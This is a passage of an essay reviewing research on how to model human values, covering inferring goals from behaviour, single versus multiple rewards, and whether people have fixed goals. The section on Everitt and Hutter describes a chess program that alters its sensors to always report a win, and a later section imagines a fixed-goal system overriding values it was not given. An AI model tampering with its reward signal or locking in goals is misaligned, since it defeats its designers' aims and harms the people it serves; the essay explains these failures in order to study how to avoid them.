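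Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe an explanation. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of the drinker are absurd:

- He wants nothing, and his planner is just a list of what he does in each situation.
- He wants only to do exactly what he does, and always succeeds.
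- He wants only to avoid doing exactly what he does, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of his behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because any explanation that predicts his behaviour must contain enough information to describe it. A believable explanation is probably longer, since it also has to specify his biases and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include details like these.

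We can't even distinguish a set of goals from its opposite by choosing the simpler description. Suppose a father loves his children and usually chooses well for them. We can reverse both his goals and his planning, and describe him as hating his children but being very bad at harming them. This description predicts exactly the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the believable explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable explanations are longer, but they do not prove it. Even so, their work is a serious problem for anyone who favours monism for its simplicity. The second absurd explanation gives the drinker exactly one goal, and that goal is as empty as the utility function of the creature twitching on the ground.

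Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as planning well. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Later attempts to solve the problem add assumptions of this kind. Armstrong has suggested treating regret as a sign of what people really want, which would favour the second explanation of the drinker. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, reply that someone could have a disorder that made them regret every choice. Ordinary regret can mislead too, as when a man regrets not buying a lottery ticket after his usual numbers come up. In 2019 Armstrong proposed identifying a person's many preferences, combining them into a utility function, and then checking that the result is not terribly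 wrong, a check that requires someone to recognise a terrible result.

Other researchers build a particular bias into their models, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer a person's goals and the strength of the bias together. This assumption also favours the second explanation over the first, because it treats the man's neglect of tomorrow as a mistake rather than part of what he wants. It may well be a mistake, but his behaviour alone doesn't show that.

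Evidence suggests that most people want several things for their own sake, which can be a better starting assumption than that each person has a single terminal goal. Most people want to be healthy, for example, so we can start by assuming that a heavy drinker probably cares about more than drink. But we can't infer from this how much he cares about his health, which is what someone trying to help him would most need to know.

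### Treating reward as evidence

Another way to model what people value is to use the brain's own reward signal. If a high reading on that signal is all that matters, the best thing anyone could do for you is to implant an electrode and turn up the current. (They would have to choose a signal first, since wanting and liking can come apart.)

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in machines. A chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Suppose it wins nine games in ten and loses the rest. Its expected reward from playing is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it could also alter its sensors so that they always reported a win, its expected reward would be 1, so a program that maximises reward would do that instead of trying to win. Everitt and Hutter remark that such a program would enter the experience machine,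 whereas one that scored the state of the world itself would not.

Designers could avoid this by writing down a utility function for the program to maximise, but that is very hard for a goal as vague as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter propose a compromise in which the program treats each reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't yet know. It starts with many possible functions and rules out those that don't match the rewards it receives.

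This isn't enough by itself. If the program altered its sensors and then received a reward of 1, it would conclude that the board position was worth 1, whatever the position was. Everitt and Hutter proved that a program like this would value every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

They therefore allow the program to take an action only if two predictions of its reward agree for every state that might result. The first prediction uses everything the program knows about the world, including its sensors, and the second uses only its beliefs about which states are valuable.

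Suppose the program does not know which positions count as wins, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. If it alters its sensors, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second gives that reward a probability of one third. The predictions disagree, so the restriction forbids altering the sensors. With the restriction in place, the calculation no longer includes the reward, and the program chooses actions by how valuable it currently believes their results to be.

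Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk there should change your belief about whether you have any, but deciding to look should not. If you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you already know what you will see, so seeing it is not evidence that you have milk.

We can also treat people's enjoyment as evidence of what they value. If a woman enjoys a pottery class, that is some evidence that she values pottery. But if someone has given her a drug that would make any class enjoyable, her enjoyment is no longer evidence about pottery. Pleasure can mislead in less drastic ways too, but this approach explains how a helper could pay close attention to what people enjoy without concluding that they all want to wirehead.

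Everitt and Hutter's proof covers a program that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave open how to specify the possible utility functions reliably. People are also more complicated than the chess program, because they want pleasure itself, and their pleasure is also evidence about what else they want. The woman may go to pottery partly to enjoy herself. A model of her values should give her enjoyment some weight even when it comes from a drug, but it should also give weight to the other things she wants.

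### Four kinds of model

If people have several goals, a model has to represent them somehow. Suppose a woman has to decide each evening whether to work or see a friend. Researchers could model her choices in at least four ways:

| Kind of model | How it represents her choice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One number | It gives each possible evening a single score | The score doesn't reveal which goal it came from |
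| Several objectives | It scores work and friendship separately, then applies a rule for choosing | Someone has to find the right rule |
| Values that depend on context | It changes the weight of each goal when she is tired, lonely or near a deadline | With enough contexts, it can fit any behaviour |
| Competing subsystems | It has a separate part for each goal, and the parts compete or vote | The parts may work against each other |

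These models can overlap. For example, a single score can depend partly on how tired she is, since working an evening when she is tired is a different outcome from working one when she is fresh.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the first kind of model with the last in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They simulated an animal that moved around a grid looking for four resources, such as food and water. Its internal level of each resource fell steadily, and it had to keep all four levels near 5. One version of the animal learned from a single reward that combined all four needs. The other had four learners, each rating every possible move by one need alone, and made the move with the highest total rating.

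The version with four learners stabilized its levels sooner than the version with the combined reward. It also needed almost no random exploration, probably because a move that served one need gave the other learners new experience. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither version had encountered. The other three levels stayed stable in the version with four learners, but in the version with the combined reward they drifted and did not clearly recover.

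The combined reward also produced something like dominance. In Dulberg's formula, the total need is the square root of the sum of each shortfall raised to the fourth power. Suppose the animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. One unit of food lowers the total from 9.06 to 4.12, while one unit of water lowers it only to 9, so the food is about 90 times as rewarding as the water. For the separate learners, it is only 5 times as rewarding.

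*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) built on this work and found that the advantage of separate learners persisted as the number of needs grew. It suggests this may be why people have so often described themselves as having "multiple selves". *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, treats the work as an extension of earlier models in which a single learner handles all the body's needs.

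These simulations show that an animal with several needs might benefit from a separate system for each. They are not evidence that people have several terminal goals, because the researchers gave both versions four needs to begin with. The versions differed only in whether they combined those needs before learning or when choosing a move.

### Whether one reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Researchers call this the *reward hypothesis*. In 2021 Sutton and three colleagues, led by David Silver, argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general.

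Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that animals and people have several objectives that no single reward can capture. One of their arguments is that the brain weighs goals differently at different times, valuing food more when an animal is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty. This doesn't rule out a single reward, because the reward can depend on how hungry or thirsty the animal is.

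They also argue that a weighted sum of objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose a man can spend ten evenings with friends, ten playing music, or four on each, with the other two lost to travelling. If the two weights add up to 1, the mixture always scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes him pick the mixture, although many people would. Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them gives 16 for the mixture and 0 for either extreme. The example counts against fixed weights, but a single number can still rank the mixture first.

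Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single reward is enough. Four of their five conditions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to whole sequences of events. The fifth says that if the same step comes before two possible futures, it must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the step. When a person's preferences meet all five conditions, and only then, we can write the value of a step followed by a future as:

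*u*(step, then future) = *r*(step) + *γ*(step) × *u*(future)

Here *r* is the reward for the step and *γ* is a number from 0 to 1. For example, if a chore has a reward of −1 and a *γ* of 0.9, doing it first lowers the value of a future worth 10 to 8, and of one worth 20 to 17.

Some ordinary preferences break these conditions. Suppose a woman wants soup at one meal and bread at the other, but doesn't mind which comes first. If she has soup for lunch, bread must get a higher reward than soup at dinner, and if she has bread for lunch, soup must. A reward that depends only on what she eats at dinner can't do both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks are impossible to express for reasons like this. In this example, the reward can still be a single number if it also depends on what she had for lunch.

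Limits cause a different problem. Suppose a father wants to earn as much as he can while averaging at least ten hours a week with his children. He prefers a job that leaves him 10 hours with them and pays $1,000 a week to one that leaves 8 hours and pays $2,000, which breaks his rule. Now suppose he will toss a coin and, if it lands tails, take a third job with 12 hours and $500. If he picks the first job for heads, he can expect 11 hours and $750. If he picks the second, he can expect 10 hours and $1,250, which his rule allows, so he now prefers the second job. This breaks the condition that mixing in the same third option should not reverse a preference, so no single reward can represent his rule.

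A strict ranking of goals breaks the condition about gambles. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than none. No gamble involving that outcome can then be as good as a safe outcome, so we need two numbers to rank the options. The first is the chance of avoiding the disaster, and the second is used only to break ties. Designers might want a machine to put safety first in this way, but most people don't. They accept a small risk of death for a small gain, as when they cross a busy street to pick up $10.

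The other option is to deny that people can compare all their goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Under that hypothesis, the university that couldn't weigh research against teaching would have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, or admit that its goals were not fully formed.

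There is evidence that people's choices often break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing them, so people may have consistent goals but pursue them badly. That is possible, but it raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. If someone makes circular choices between three apartments, we can't tell from the choices alone whether her goals or her planning are at fault.

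*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) presents a method for turning a description of a task into a single weighted sum. The method identifies the outcomes that matter and removes terms that overlap, and people then choose between examples to narrow down the weights. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form in which we express a goal from what the goal is about. On that distinction, a single reward is a way of expressing a goal, and the goal may be about many things.

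Like utility functions, the reward hypothesis doesn't settle how many goals a person has. The dispute matters more for how we should record people's values. If the man who ranked his weeks by 3 × (evenings with friends) + 2 × (concerts) later comes to care more about friends and less about music, the weights might become 5 and 1. A week that used to score 6 would then score 10 if he spent two evenings with friends, or 3 if he went to three concerts. Anyone who had kept only the totals would have to start again. This is a good reason to keep goals separate in a model, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend, even if a single number would predict today's choices equally well.

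### Whether there are values to find

Alexey Turchin, first author of the review that discusses Armstrong's ideas, doubts that there is anything definite to model. In his view, "human values" are useful descriptions of behaviour and don't exist as such in the brain. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which we could describe as one mountain, two or three, depending on how closely we look. We can learn about people's values from their words, private thoughts, emotions, actions and brain activity, but these may suggest different values. He also stresses how much behaviour depends on the situation, using the seminary students as an example.

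Turchin and Denkenberger review 22 researchers, some with more than one theory of what human values are. They take the number of well-supported theories as a sign that values are hard to define.

A description of someone's goals can be right or wrong even if the number of goals it lists is partly arbitrary. It may be arbitrary whether we list friendship and family as one value or two, but there is still a fact about whether a man would visit his sick brother if it brought him no pleasure, money or praise. This is a reason to doubt that anyone has an exact number of terminal goals, but not that people have more than one, because any sensible way of dividing up their goals would separate a brother's health from the taste of a peach.

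De Font-Reaulx is much more optimistic than Turchin. He says he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He hasn't seen the cousin around scorpions, but he can infer this preference from other things the cousin must want, such as staying healthy. In the same way, we can predict that people would want to avoid a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

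De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose Miriam places a value of −100 on having flu, and a vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A utility function that only listed the scores 15 and −100 would leave out the connection between them.

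He concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, but his examples support a weaker claim, that the formula can predict a person's instrumental values once we know what they want for its own sake. The scorpion is also an easy case because nearly all the cousin's goals count against it. Suppose we wanted to predict whether the cousin would leave his parents behind and move abroad for a better job. The formula could help us work out the consequences of moving, but we would have to find out separately how much he cares about money, work and family.

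*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that no formula could capture human values. Heylighen says that natural selection gave animals many "vicarious selectors", which rule out harmful actions before they can kill the animal. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without having to find out whether it is poisonous. Later selectors work further ahead, so a person can avoid a thorny bush by imagining the pain. According to Heylighen, the selectors work on different problems and over different periods, and the brain never adds them up into a single utility.

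He also argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function. A shopper might care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability and environmental impact, and could keep adding to the list. Even with 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant a chair was, or whether safety mattered three times as much as elegance or only one and a half times. She also relies on many values she isn't aware of.

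This convincingly explains why lists of values are always incomplete, but it doesn't show that the brain never uses a common scale. The rats that traded sugar against stimulation behaved as if they had one, and people can often choose consistently without being able to state how much weight they give each value. Dulberg's simulated animal also shows that a single number can express the aim of keeping several things within limits, at least when there are only four.

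Heylighen suggests that language models avoid the problem by learning people's unstated values from what they write. This may work better than any list of values. But people write a lot about what they think they should want, so a model trained on the drinker's diary might capture only what he felt in the mornings.

### A fixed goal for people or for their helpers

The writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection to monism, that people's goals are not fixed. He imagines a mind, the *wrapper-mind*, in which a single goal directs all other thinking and never changes, however much the mind learns.

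People do not have a single fixed terminal goal. A person might love spaceships at eight, engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. She doesn't treat physics as a better way to get spaceships, and she has no wish to go back to what she wanted at eight. Her goals developed along with her understanding. Even a parent's "unconditional" love depends on beliefs about what the child is, and might not survive if a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's. People are also very good at working out how to achieve things, but they use this ability for one goal after another and don't need a final goal to direct it.

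A monist could say that all these changes follow from a single, very complicated goal, which the person would discover if she thought for long enough. Vladimir Nesov described this as the standard position in a discussion with nostalgebraist's readers. On this view, complexity is no evidence against a fixed goal, since a fixed goal can have many details.

But if those details include several things she wants for their own sake, this is pluralism under a single name, like the inclusive reading of Aristotle. She might also reach different goals depending on the order in which she thought about things. If reading a novel first would lead her to one answer and reading a physics textbook first would lead her to another, neither answer was her goal all along.

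Nesov agrees that people don't have fixed goals of this kind, but he thinks it may still be right for them to build a system that does, to manage the future on their behalf. A system with a fixed goal doesn't waste effort undoing its own work, and he thinks leaving most of the universe unused would be an enormous loss.

The drinker, for example, is wasteful when he buys a bottle each evening and pours half of it away each morning. He would do better for both his pleasure and his health if he settled on drinking only on Saturdays and kept to it. Anyone looking after his interests could then follow one consistent policy, though it would still serve both goals.

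The strongest objection to Nesov's proposal is that a fixed goal preserves any mistakes in it. If someone had built such a system for the girl when she was eight, it would still be supplying her with spaceships at thirty. nostalgebraist adds that a powerful system tends to push things to extremes, so even one whose goal matched hers almost perfectly could ruin whatever that goal left out. If the goal included everything she valued except privacy, the system might leave her with none.

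A system could instead have the fixed goal of helping her with whatever she comes to value. That avoids the problem of the spaceships, and it may be the best version of Nesov's idea. But the system would need a rule for which changes in her values to accept. It should presumably accept changes that come from learning physics and reject those caused by an electrode that makes her indifferent to her children. Many changes fall between these, such as those that follow a new religion, a bad marriage or ten years of drinking. The system's designers would have to decide in advance how to treat them, and they might disagree with each other or with her.
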